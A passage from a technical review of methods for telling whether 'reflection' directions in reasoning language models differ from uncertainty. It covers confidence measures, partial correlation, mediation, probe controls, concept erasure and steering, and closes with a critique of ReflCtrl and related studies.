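Other studies have found that confidence measures have different strengths. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and stated confidence ranked an 8-billion-parameter model's correct forecasts above its incorrect ones equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe had less than half the calibration error (0.044 compared with 0.093). In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, verbal confidence and agreement between repeated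 answers had similar calibration errors, but agreement was more than twice as good on a measure of how well confidence levels separate accurate from inaccurate answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted intermediate steps that stated confidence missed.

### Several variables called uncertainty

The evidence therefore suggests that uncertainty in a language model consists of at least four related variables that can change separately: the spread of next-token probabilities, the probability of the chosen answer, the expected success rate on a problem, and an evaluation after the answer that is linked to readiness to commit. The confidence rating a model states draws on some of these and on components that inflate it. The table shows how closely some of the variables are related.

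| Quantities compared | Model | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence and answer probability, as measured (Kumaran and colleagues) | Four models | Correlation of about 0.3–0.4 |
| Directions for verbal confidence and answer probability (Kumaran) | Gemma 3 27B | Cosine of about 0.80 |
| The same two directions (Kumaran) | Gemma 4 31B | Cosine of 0.35–0.48 |
| Directions for committing and being correct (Kumaran) | Gemma 4 31B | Cosine of −0.01 |

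These figures come from few models, mostly ones giving short answers without a chain of thought, and some of the low values may reflect measurement noise. The measures may also each capture part of a single richer state. In the abstention study, activations just before the answer predicted both verbal confidence and answer probability, and each measure added almost nothing to what the activations already explained. Even then, the state would have several dimensions, because the activations predicted much about each measure that the other measure didn't.

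Anyone who claims that a reflection feature is "just uncertainty" therefore needs to specify which kind of uncertainty they mean. A reflection direction could be nearly parallel to a direction for readiness to commit and almost perpendicular to one for correctness, so two research groups that each tested one of these could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The size of an overlap is also hard to interpret. In Gemma 4, the directions for verbal confidence and answer probability have a cosine of about 0.4, and researchers call both confidence. A reflection direction with a cosine of 0.4 to the verbal confidence direction would be about as close to it as the answer probability direction is.

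## Methods for separating behaviour from uncertainty

Researchers can try to separate reflection from uncertainty by controlling which examples they compare, how they analyse them, or what they change inside the model. If the measure of uncertainty is noisy, most of these controls leave some of uncertainty's effect in the comparison. Most also remove part of what the researchers want to study if uncertainty causes reflection.

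### Matching the examples

The most direct control is to compare steps that differ only in behaviour. Researchers pair each step where the model reflects with one where it doesn't, taken from an attempt at the same problem, at a similar position in the trace and in the same band of token entropy. They subtract one activation from the other and average the differences over all pairs. Using the same problem cancels out difficulty and topic, matching position cancels out most of the effect of progress through the trace, and matching entropy should cancel out uncertainty.

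How much uncertainty matching cancels depends on how reliable the measure is. In the earlier toy calculation, reflecting steps were 0.8 units more uncertain than other steps, and the reflection direction had a cosine of 0.62 with the uncertainty direction. Suppose the matching measure has a reliability of 0.5 within each class, meaning that half its variance is noise. A reflecting step with a low reading is then often an uncertain step whose reading was lowered by noise. Matched steps therefore still differ by (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4 units on average, and the cosine falls only to 0.37.

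Entropy at a step boundary also partly reflects whether the model might reflect, not just how uncertain it is about the answer. If the model is equally likely to write "Wait" or "So", entropy is high even if it is confident in its answer. Matching on this entropy therefore removes some of the variation in behaviour and may leave much of the variation in uncertainty about the answer. A better measure would be how much the model's answers agree when it has to answer immediately.

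A direction from matched examples may also work only for the problem it came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 25 tasks. They copied activations from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. For each question, they built a direction from the correct and incorrect groups of activations in its chain. Rotating the 8-billion-parameter model's activation to point along the question's direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Using the average direction for the task left accuracy at 46%.

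The labels depended on the correct answer, so the directions may partly encode that answer, which would explain why they don't transfer. But a matched reflection direction might also fail to transfer, so researchers need to test it on new problems before treating it as general.

### Partial correlation and noisy measures

When matching would discard too many examples, researchers can remove uncertainty statistically. Let P be the projection on the reflection direction, R whether the next step is a reflection, and U uncertainty. The partial correlation between P and R, controlling for U, is

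r(P,R | U) = (r_PR − r_PU · r_RU) / √((1 − r_PU²)(1 − r_RU²))

Suppose the projection P and reflection R have a correlation of 0.5, and uncertainty has a correlation of 0.7 with P and 0.6 with R. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.57, so the partial correlation is 0.14. Controlling for uncertainty removes most of the correlation between P and R.

Residualisation gives the same number in two steps. Researchers fit one linear regression that predicts P from U and another that predicts R from U, then correlate the two sets of residuals.

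The calculation assumes that U is a perfect measure of uncertainty. With a reliability of 0.5, its correlations with P and R shrink by a factor of √0.5, to about 0.49 and 0.42. The correlation between P and R is still 0.5, and the partial correlation becomes

(0.5 − 0.21) / √(0.755 × 0.82) ≈ 0.37

The model has not changed, but the reflection direction now appears to contain much information beyond uncertainty. Even a pure proxy for uncertainty would pass this test. If P predicted reflection only through its link with uncertainty, the correlation between P and R would be 0.42 and the true partial correlation would be zero, but controlling for the noisy measure of uncertainty would give a partial correlation of 0.27.

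A reliability of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic, since verbal confidence and answer probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested. Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring the same kind of uncertainty twice, for example from two separate sets of sampled answers. They can then use that estimate to correct the correlations before calculating the partial correlation.

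Variance partitioning uses the same data to divide the explained variation in reflection into three parts. Researchers predict reflection from the projection alone, from uncertainty alone and from both. Each predictor's unique share is the gain in explained variation from adding it to the other, and the rest is shared. The table gives the results for the worked example.

| Share of the variance in reflection | Uncertainty measured perfectly | Reliability of 0.5 |
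|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 1% | 11% |
| Uncertainty only | 12% | 4% |
| Shared | 24% | 14% |
| Total explained | 37% | 29% |

If uncertainty is measured with noise, some of its contribution is wrongly attributed to the projection. Even with perfect measurement, the overlap between the two is hard to interpret, because both could reflect the same variable, one could cause the other, or they could have a common cause.

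### Removing the effect of length

Controlling for trace length can change a result substantially. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracks the path of a model's hidden state as the model writes its trace. It measures the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the path. Harder problems produce longer traces, whose paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps.

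In six reasoning models on competitive programming problems, difficulty and directness had a median correlation of −0.73, so traces on harder problems seemed to wander more. Regressing directness on the logarithm of trace length left residuals whose median correlation with difficulty was +0.41, so traces on harder problems were more direct than their length would predict. The median correlation for these residuals was −0.04 in comparable models without reasoning training.

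The corrected value depends on how length is assumed to affect directness. Using one over the square root of length produced nearly the same pattern across models as the original correction (correlation 0.96). Taking logarithms of both length and directness gave results uncorrelated with the original (−0.003), and comparing traces within bands of similar length gave a negative correlation (−0.62). Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning models and the others remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. The existence of the gap is therefore more credible than the exact figure of +0.41.

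Trace length is partly a consequence of reflection, since every recheck makes the trace longer. Suppose difficulty and a habit of needless rechecking are unrelated, but both lengthen traces. Among traces of equal length, those on easy problems will contain more needless rechecking, because something other than difficulty must have made them long. Controlling for total length would therefore create a negative correlation between difficulty and needless rechecking. The number of tokens written before the step is a safer control, because the step can't affect it.

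### When uncertainty is part of the mechanism

A partial correlation near zero seems to show that a reflection direction is only a measure of uncertainty. It can also arise when the direction represents something else that makes the model reflect by way of uncertainty. Suppose the direction responds when two calculations disagree, the disagreement lowers the model's confidence, and the low confidence triggers a check:

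disagreement → uncertainty → reflection

If these are the only links, the direction no longer correlates with reflection once uncertainty is held fixed, even though it represents a real and separate cause. The correlation would also disappear if the direction were just a noisy copy of uncertainty.

A similar problem arises if uncertainty causes the model's readiness to reflect and the direction represents that readiness. Suppose uncertainty accounts for 90% of the variance in readiness, and readiness has a correlation of 0.6 with reflection. Controlling for uncertainty would lower that correlation to 0.23, although readiness still produces the reflection. In a small or noisy dataset, 0.23 could easily be indistinguishable from zero. A correlation that disappears therefore supports the upstream-cause account as much as the same-variable account.

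Mediation analysis estimates these paths instead of removing them. It fits one regression for the effect of a cause on an intermediate variable (the mediator) and another for the mediator's effect on the outcome with the cause held constant. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the indirect effect, and dividing this by the total effect gives the proportion mediated.

Mediation analysis requires researchers to decide in advance which variable comes first. With the correlations from the worked example, 18% of uncertainty's effect on reflection passes through the projection if uncertainty comes first, but 69% of the projection's effect passes through uncertainty if the projection comes first. Both orderings fit the data equally well, so the analysis can't show which variable is the cause.

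Gjølbye and colleagues also show that these proportions can be unstable. They had three language models label each sentence of the traces by behaviour, then estimated the share of the link between difficulty and corrected directness that each behaviour accounted for. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 82% for changing strategy and 98% for expressing uncertainty. They add up to more than 100% because the analysis considered each behaviour separately and the two can occur together. In a 32-billion-parameter model, they were 145% and 141%. A single share can exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For instance, an indirect effect of 0.29 and a direct effect of −0.09 give a total of 0.20 and a share of 145%.

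The researchers call these results descriptive because the behaviour labels and the directness values came from the same traces. Mediation analysis can also mislead when the mediator is nearly identical to the outcome, as in the abstention study. It is more convincing when researchers change the mediator themselves and measure it before the outcome.

### Control tasks with random labels

All these statistics assume that a probe's success reflects information in the activations, but a flexible probe may instead have memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for memorisation in probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags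 only by memorising which tag belongs to which word.

A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels attached to words.

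Low selectivity can have causes other than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when probes used activations from an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a fairly trivial task, without the ambiguity of real language.

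For reflection, the more serious limitation is that random labels only test for memorisation. A reflection probe that detected only low confidence would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would pass this control. A useful control has to keep the suspected confound in the labels and randomise everything else.

Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for position. Activations from early in the chain were more likely to produce a correct answer when copied, so a probe could have succeeded just by estimating position. They trained two control probes. In the origin control, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its success rate but the labels no longer corresponded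 to individual activations.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.599 (0.197) |
| Within-position control | 0.552 (0.284) | 0.532 (0.263) |

The probes outperformed the within-position control on every task in both models, so position can't explain their success. Question difficulty still could, because the shuffle mixed labels from different questions, and a probe that only recognised easy questions would also outperform this control.

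A similar control for reflection would shuffle the labels among steps from the same problem that have similar positions and levels of uncertainty. If a probe trained on the real labels did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would have no detectable information about reflection beyond the problem, position and uncertainty. If it did better, the advantage could still come from uncertainty that the researchers' measure had missed.

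A search through thousands of SAE features needs a further correction, because some will match the labels by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared each feature with an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. In a sentiment task with a 70-million-parameter model, 129 of 512 features passed this test. The test reduces chance findings, but a feature could still pass because it tracks a confound that isn't among the features.

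### Two targets at the same position

Another way to find out what a probe detects is to train a second probe, with the same design and at the same token, to predict a competing variable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses this method on probes that predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. Such a probe might detect a decision, or only the word the model is about to write.

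In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B solved puzzles with several candidate answers, with its thinking mode turned off. The analysis used the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, as long as it hadn't yet named the right one. At this token, one probe predicted the candidate the model would name next and another predicted its final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, so in these puzzles the activations mostly revealed the next word rather than the final answer.

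The pattern reversed in a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points above its baseline, while the probe for the next option mentioned was 23 points above its own. The model, task, token positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. Findings about what reflection directions detect may also not carry over between settings.

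The method also depends on both probes being able to learn. When Han and colleagues ran the puzzles with the second type of probe, the probes for the next candidate did about as well as guessing, even on their training data. They therefore discarded the comparison instead of concluding that the information was missing. In the original puzzle experiment, they checked the probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal for the final answer. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that form, though the model might encode its answer differently.

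The same approach would suit reflection directions. Just before a step begins, separate probes could predict whether the next word is a cue such as "Wait", whether the step checks earlier work, and whether the current answer is uncertain. Steps that begin with "Wait" but check nothing, and steps that check earlier work but begin with other words, would separate the first two probes.

### Erasing uncertainty from the activations

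Probes can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Amnesic probing, as Han and colleagues describe it, removes a property from the activations and tests whether the model's behaviour changes. To study reflection, researchers would remove information about uncertainty while the model runs and see whether it still rechecks its work at the same points.

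Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a property from a model's activations. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the property, remove the direction the probe uses from every activation, and repeat until a new probe can no longer predict the property. Gjølbye and colleagues used INLP to remove difficulty from saved activations of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On programming problems, three rounds reduced the share of variance in difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%. The corrected correlation between difficulty and directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

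They conclude that the difficulty direction doesn't drive the pattern in directness. But the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and directness depends on all of them, so removing any three would probably change it very little. They also edited saved activations, so the edits couldn't affect the model's behaviour.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a property in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, or equivalently when the activations have zero covariance with the class labels. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

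r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Removing the difference in means also makes the averages equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this simpler method is the same as LEACE when activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in every direction.

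Erasing one property from a model's activations can remove part of another when the two are correlated. Suppose an activation is u·U + b·B, where u and b are the amounts of uncertainty and reflection, and U and B are their directions. Both amounts have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The activation's covariance with uncertainty then lies along U + 0.6·B, which is partly in the reflection direction. LEACE can keep only b − 0.6u, the one combination of u and b that is uncorrelated with uncertainty. This captures 64% of the variance in reflection. Erasing uncertainty removes the other 36%, although the model represented the two separately.

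Erasure can also remove too little. In the same example, b − 0.6u still changes with uncertainty among steps with the same amount of reflection, so a probe can recover uncertainty within that group. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for two correlated yes-or-no labels in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If erasure removes one label across the whole dataset but leaves any linear signal for the other, the erased label remains linearly detectable within at least one group of examples that have the same value of the other label. They found this remaining signal in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

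Their alternative equalises the averages within each group. For reflection, it would remove the average difference between uncertain and confident steps separately for reflecting and non-reflecting steps. In the toy example, this removes U and leaves B intact. An observer could still guess that reflecting steps are more uncertain on average, because the method keeps the information about reflection.

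Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear traces. If confident steps have values of −1 and +1 along some direction and uncertain steps have −3 and +3, both classes average zero and a linear probe fails. Distance from zero still separates them, and later layers could use it because they are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues repeat the erasure at every layer, which makes the property harder to recover, but each erasure is still linear.

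A model that keeps reflecting after its uncertainty signal is erased may be using uncertainty information that the erasure missed. If it stops reflecting, the erasure may have removed part of the reflection signal too. Removing random directions that change the activations by the same amount would at least show whether general damage to the model could explain the result.

### Steering into unnatural states

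Steering avoids some of these problems, but it may provide little evidence about how the model normally works if it puts the model in a state the model never reaches without steering.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves an exact version of this concern, which is that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. Prompts are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered activation and any one of these points is a smooth function of the model's parameters, and this kind of function is either zero everywhere or almost never zero. The proof constructs parameters for which the distance isn't zero, so it is almost never zero. The result covers directions computed as differences in means. Even if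 someone designs a vector to match a natural activation at one token, the match almost surely ends at the next.

They also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and no long reasoning traces. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for steered activations.

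The theorem is less damaging to reflection research than it may seem. Adding a tiny amount of random noise would also produce an activation that no prompt matches, yet the model would probably behave as before. The important question is how far steering moves the model from its natural states, and Mishra and colleagues leave it open. When they chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, so the steered activations were at least closer to their own starting points than to those of other prompts.

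*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a more informative test, comparing the change caused by steering with a matched natural change at the same place in the network. For reflection, the natural change is the difference in activations between reflecting and non-reflecting steps in attempts at the same problem. If steering has to move the activation five times that far before the model writes "Wait", the result is weak evidence about ordinary reflection.

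Replacing an activation with a natural one from elsewhere in the trace avoids invented values. In an exploratory test on the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the one before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Random noise of matched size had almost no effect. However, a swap transfers everything in the activation, so swapping between a confident and an uncertain step would transfer position, wording and readiness to reflect along with uncertainty.

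Steering experiments also need control directions. Gjølbye and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at nine strengths along a difficulty direction, a direction at right angles to it, and a random direction. All three gave similar results, and reasoning length stayed within about 5%. Without the controls, ordinary variation between runs could have been mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

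The choice of vector may explain the failure to find an effect. The vector was the weights of a probe, which need not point in the direction in which the classes differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probe weights had a median cosine similarity with that direction of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

### A design that separates the five accounts

A better experiment would combine several of these controls and change one candidate cause at a time. It could run an open-weight reasoning model 50 times on each of 100 problems, using half the problems to find directions and the other half to test them. Researchers would pause each trace just after the model proposes an answer, because uncertainty about an answer is hard to define before there is one.

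At each pause, they would sample two sets of 20 continuations. In the first set, the model would write its next step freely, and a judge would decide whether the step checks earlier work, whatever words it uses. The share of steps that do is the probability of reflection. In the second set, the model would have to answer immediately, and the spread of its answers would measure uncertainty before any further reasoning. Comparing two halves of these answers would give an estimate of how reliable the uncertainty measure is.

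The researchers would compute the reflection and uncertainty directions as differences in means, comparing steps from the same problem at similar positions. For the uncertainty direction, they would also compare only steps with similar probabilities of reflection, so that it doesn't pick up the behaviour. They would then remove from the reflection direction its component along the uncertainty direction and steer with the remainder. They would keep all steering within the natural range and use random directions of the same size as controls.

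They would make five changes at the paused points:

- Steer towards higher uncertainty and measure checking.
- Steer with the remainder of the reflection direction, measuring checking and, separately, confidence before the model writes anything new. Otherwise a recheck could itself change the model's confidence.
- Insert an error into a side calculation that doesn't affect the answer, keeping only cases where the immediate answers agree as much as before.
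- Tell the model that the problem comes from a hard contest, while resetting its projection on the uncertainty direction to the original value.
- Reword the preceding text to remove cue words and hedging without changing the argument.

| Account | Higher uncertainty | Remainder of the reflection direction | Harmless error | Hard label, uncertainty fixed | Cue words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
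| Same-variable | More checking | No more effect than a random direction | No extra checking | No extra checking | No change |
| Upstream-cause | More checking | More checking, same confidence | No extra checking | No extra checking | No change |
| Common-cause | No extra checking | More checking, same confidence | No extra checking | More checking | No change |
| Surface-cue | No extra checking | More cue words, few real checks | No extra checking | No extra checking | Projection on the reflection direction falls |
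| Separate-trigger | Little extra checking | More checking, same confidence | More checking | No extra checking | No change |

Only the second test distinguishes the same-variable account from the upstream-cause account, so it needs the most care. If the researchers estimate the uncertainty direction badly, the remainder will still contain some uncertainty and could increase checking even if the same-variable account is correct. Measuring confidence helps to detect this, because leftover uncertainty should also lower confidence.

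Detecting a partial correlation of 0.14 with 80% power takes about 400 independent observations. Pauses within the same problem aren't independent, so the experiment would need more than 400 pauses. If several causes contribute to reflection, more than one test should show an effect. For example, if steering towards uncertainty raised the rate of checking from 30% to 45% and harmless errors raised it from 30% to 40%, reflection would have at least two causes. The sizes of their effects would then be more informative than a choice of one explanation.

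## Whether uncertainty rises before reflection

Most of the evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection comes from measuring uncertainty in ordinary traces, without any intervention, and checking whether it is higher where the model reflects. *ReflCtrl* makes the clearest claim. Yan and colleagues propose that a model starts to reflect when it is uncertain about its current line of reasoning. Their two tests both found an association between uncertainty and reflection, but neither compared attempts at the same problem.

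### Predicting correctness from reflection directions

Yan and colleagues labelled a step as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They recorded activations at the first token of each step, where they expected the decision to reflect to occur. In each layer, they computed one difference in means for the attention output and another for the feed-forward output, which gives 64 reflection directions for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers.

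When a step's first token is "Wait", the directions can encode that word as well as whatever led to it. The choice of labels seems to matter less, since directions based on a language model's labels instead of keywords had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the originals and steered the model about equally well.

The first test is the correctness classifier described earlier, a logistic regression on the projections at the token that ends the trace. On grade-school mathematics, it had a higher AUROC than a classifier that used the whole final-layer activation: 0.772 against 0.736 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.564 against 0.555 for QwQ-32B, and 0.850 against 0.716 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers took this better performance with far fewer inputs as evidence that the directions encode uncertainty.

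The comparison is uneven because the projections use every layer, while the baseline uses only the last. The projections could have done better because earlier layers contain more information about correctness. Projecting onto 64 random directions would test this, but the paper and its appendices report neither this control nor results for a single layer. The regression can also give some projections positive weights and others negative ones, so a high AUROC doesn't show that reflection-like states are associated with wrong answers.

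The result for QwQ-32B is too imprecise to support or contradict the claim. The model solves 96.5% of the problems, which leaves about 46 wrong answers in a test set of 1,319. With so few, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the observed 0.564 is indistinguishable from chance.

Yan and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of correct answers that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The classifier's F1 for the 8-billion-parameter model is 0.948, but labelling every answer correct would give the same score, because that model gets 90.1% of the problems right.

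Even a reliable classifier couldn't show whether uncertainty rises before reflection. Apart from the problem of difficulty, it uses the state at the end of the trace, after all the reflection has happened.

### Entropy in the preceding step

The second test is more direct because it measures uncertainty itself, in the step before a reflection. The researchers computed the entropy of every token that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote on the 1,319 problems. This gave 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps, and in 16,582 of them the second step was a reflection.

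| Entropy of the first step | Before reflection | Before other steps | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over its tokens | 0.734 | 0.599 | 0.38 |
| Highest single token | 2.401 | 2.028 | 0.50 |

The effect size is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups are roughly normal with similar spread, it converts to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

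where d is the effect size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.64, so the groups overlap heavily. Suppose someone flagged every step whose highest entropy was above the midpoint between the two means. Reflection would follow about 42% of the flagged steps and 25% of the others. Uncertainty could still matter more than these numbers suggest, because token entropy is a noisy measure of doubt about the answer.

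Difficulty could contribute to the gap because the pairs come from many problems, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If half of all steps came from easy questions and half from hard ones, the reflection rates given earlier (25.8% and 37.5%) would mean that 59% of the steps before reflection came from hard questions, compared with 46% of the other steps. Even if entropy were one standard deviation higher on hard questions, difficulty would produce an effect size of only about 0.14. Other differences between problems, such as topic, could add to this effect.

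A more serious concern is that reflections tend to come in runs, so the step before a reflection is often itself a reflection and may contain words such as "wait" that have high entropy wherever they occur. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "wait", "check" and "hold" were common among the top 5% of tokens by entropy. When Yan and colleagues had a language model mark only the first step of each run, it agreed with just 65% of the keyword labels, and one common reason for disagreement was a keyword in the middle of a run. Step length is another possible confound, since a longer step has more chances to include a high-entropy token. Comparing steps of similar length from the same problem, leaving out those that are already reflections, would address both concerns, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

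Findings also differ on whether harder problems lead to more reflection. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), reflection often made up a third or more of all steps, but that share did not reliably track difficulty. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the number of reflection words rises with problem complexity in several model families. These findings are compatible because harder problems usually have longer traces, so the total amount of reflection can rise while its share of steps stays the same.

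### What steering added

Yan and colleagues account for difficulty more carefully when they discuss accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of reflection steps rose, but they warn that this doesn't show reflection is useless, because hard questions lead to both more reflection and more errors. To separate the effect of reflection from that of difficulty, they steered the models on the same questions. The table shows the changes in token count and accuracy, with accuracy in percentage points. They subtracted the direction at twice the strength they used to add it.

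| Model and benchmark | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, grade-school problems | −48.5%, −1.75 | +124.2%, +0.16 |
| 14B, grade-school problems | −43.2%, −0.08 | +184.7%, −0.31 |
| QwQ-32B, grade-school problems | −32.4%, −0.14 | +51.6%, −0.06 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | −31.6%, −3.84 | +50.4%, +0.92 |
| 14B, MATH-500 | −32.2%, −2.22 | +74.6%, +0.42 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | −20.9%, −0.34 | +32.8%, +0.02 |

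Extra reflection took a lot of extra computation and helped very little. Removing reflection barely lowered accuracy on easy problems or in the largest model, but the smaller models lost several points on MATH-500. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost 7.7 points on high-school computer science questions.

The direction clearly affects how much a model reflects. Steering doesn't show whether it also affects uncertainty, because the researchers report neither entropy nor confidence for the steered models. Hard questions still received more reflection than easy ones after steering. The signal about difficulty might therefore lie outside the reflection direction, but subtracting the same vector at every step could also reduce reflection on both kinds of question and leave the gap in place.

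Many of the checks that steering removed may have been routine. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 277,534 steps from mathematical traces and found that checks after an answer were mostly shallow and rarely led to real revisions. This could be because models habitually recheck regardless of confidence, or because they have low confidence in answers that are already right.

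### Changes of strategy and entropy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied something rarer than rechecking: shifts, where a model abandons its strategy partway through a trace and adopts a different one. This is closer to backtracking. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then had GPT-4o look for shifts in more than a million traces. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

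Only 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Much of this gap comes from pooling the three tasks. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, and the model solved almost none of these puzzles whether it shifted or not. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) in a regression reduced this difference from 18 percentage points to about 8. A model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining difference doesn't show that shifts do harm.

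Shifts were not consistently more common in traces with higher average entropy, controlling for the problem. In mathematics, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with 42% lower odds of a shift. In crosswords the odds roughly doubled, and in Rush Hour they rose by 19%. For all tasks together the odds fell by 23%, though the 95% interval just included no change. The mathematics result is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty made models change course.

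This is weaker evidence against an uncertainty trigger than it seems. The entropy is averaged over the whole trace, including the part after the shift, so it can't show whether uncertainty rose beforehand. The regression also pooled four sampling temperatures without controlling for them. At the highest temperature, shifts were somewhat rarer than average in mathematics (2.2% of traces vs 2.6%) and twice as common as average in crosswords (2.4% vs 1.2%). Higher temperatures tend to raise entropy, so they could have produced both associations. The results are therefore compatible with the entropy gap in *ReflCtrl*, which concerns a different behaviour and only the step before it.

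Shifts did not help even when entropy was high. Among the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after controls. Among the remaining traces, those with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. After each first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Across all traces, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, because about twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. They report larger gains at high entropy, which suggests that entropy can help identify answers worth rechecking even if the model doesn't use it that way. But high-entropy first attempts may simply be wrong more often, which would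 leave more errors to correct. Some of the gain may also come from trying again, because the comparison was with the first attempt rather than with a second attempt without the cue.

### Uncertainty along the trace

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used entropy and two other measures, applying each to both the next token and the eventual answer. They summarised each measure by its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

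A classifier based on these summaries predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on grade-school mathematics, and up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. On a set of logic problems, its AUROC ranged from chance level to 0.80. In incorrect traces, most measures were higher and usually fell less as the trace went on. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so problem difficulty could explain much of this. The traces also had no labels for reflection steps, so the study can't show whether uncertainty rises just before them.

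One example from Grünefeld and colleagues shows that uncertainty can rise without leading to a correction. Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one result of a die roll was than another. It considered both the difference and the ratio of the two probabilities. When it settled on the ratio, one uncertainty measure rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. The model kept this interpretation and answered 200% instead of 25%. The largest peaks in its traces came at the opening and at the heading for the final answer, which they attribute to formatting.

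### Trace length and words of doubt

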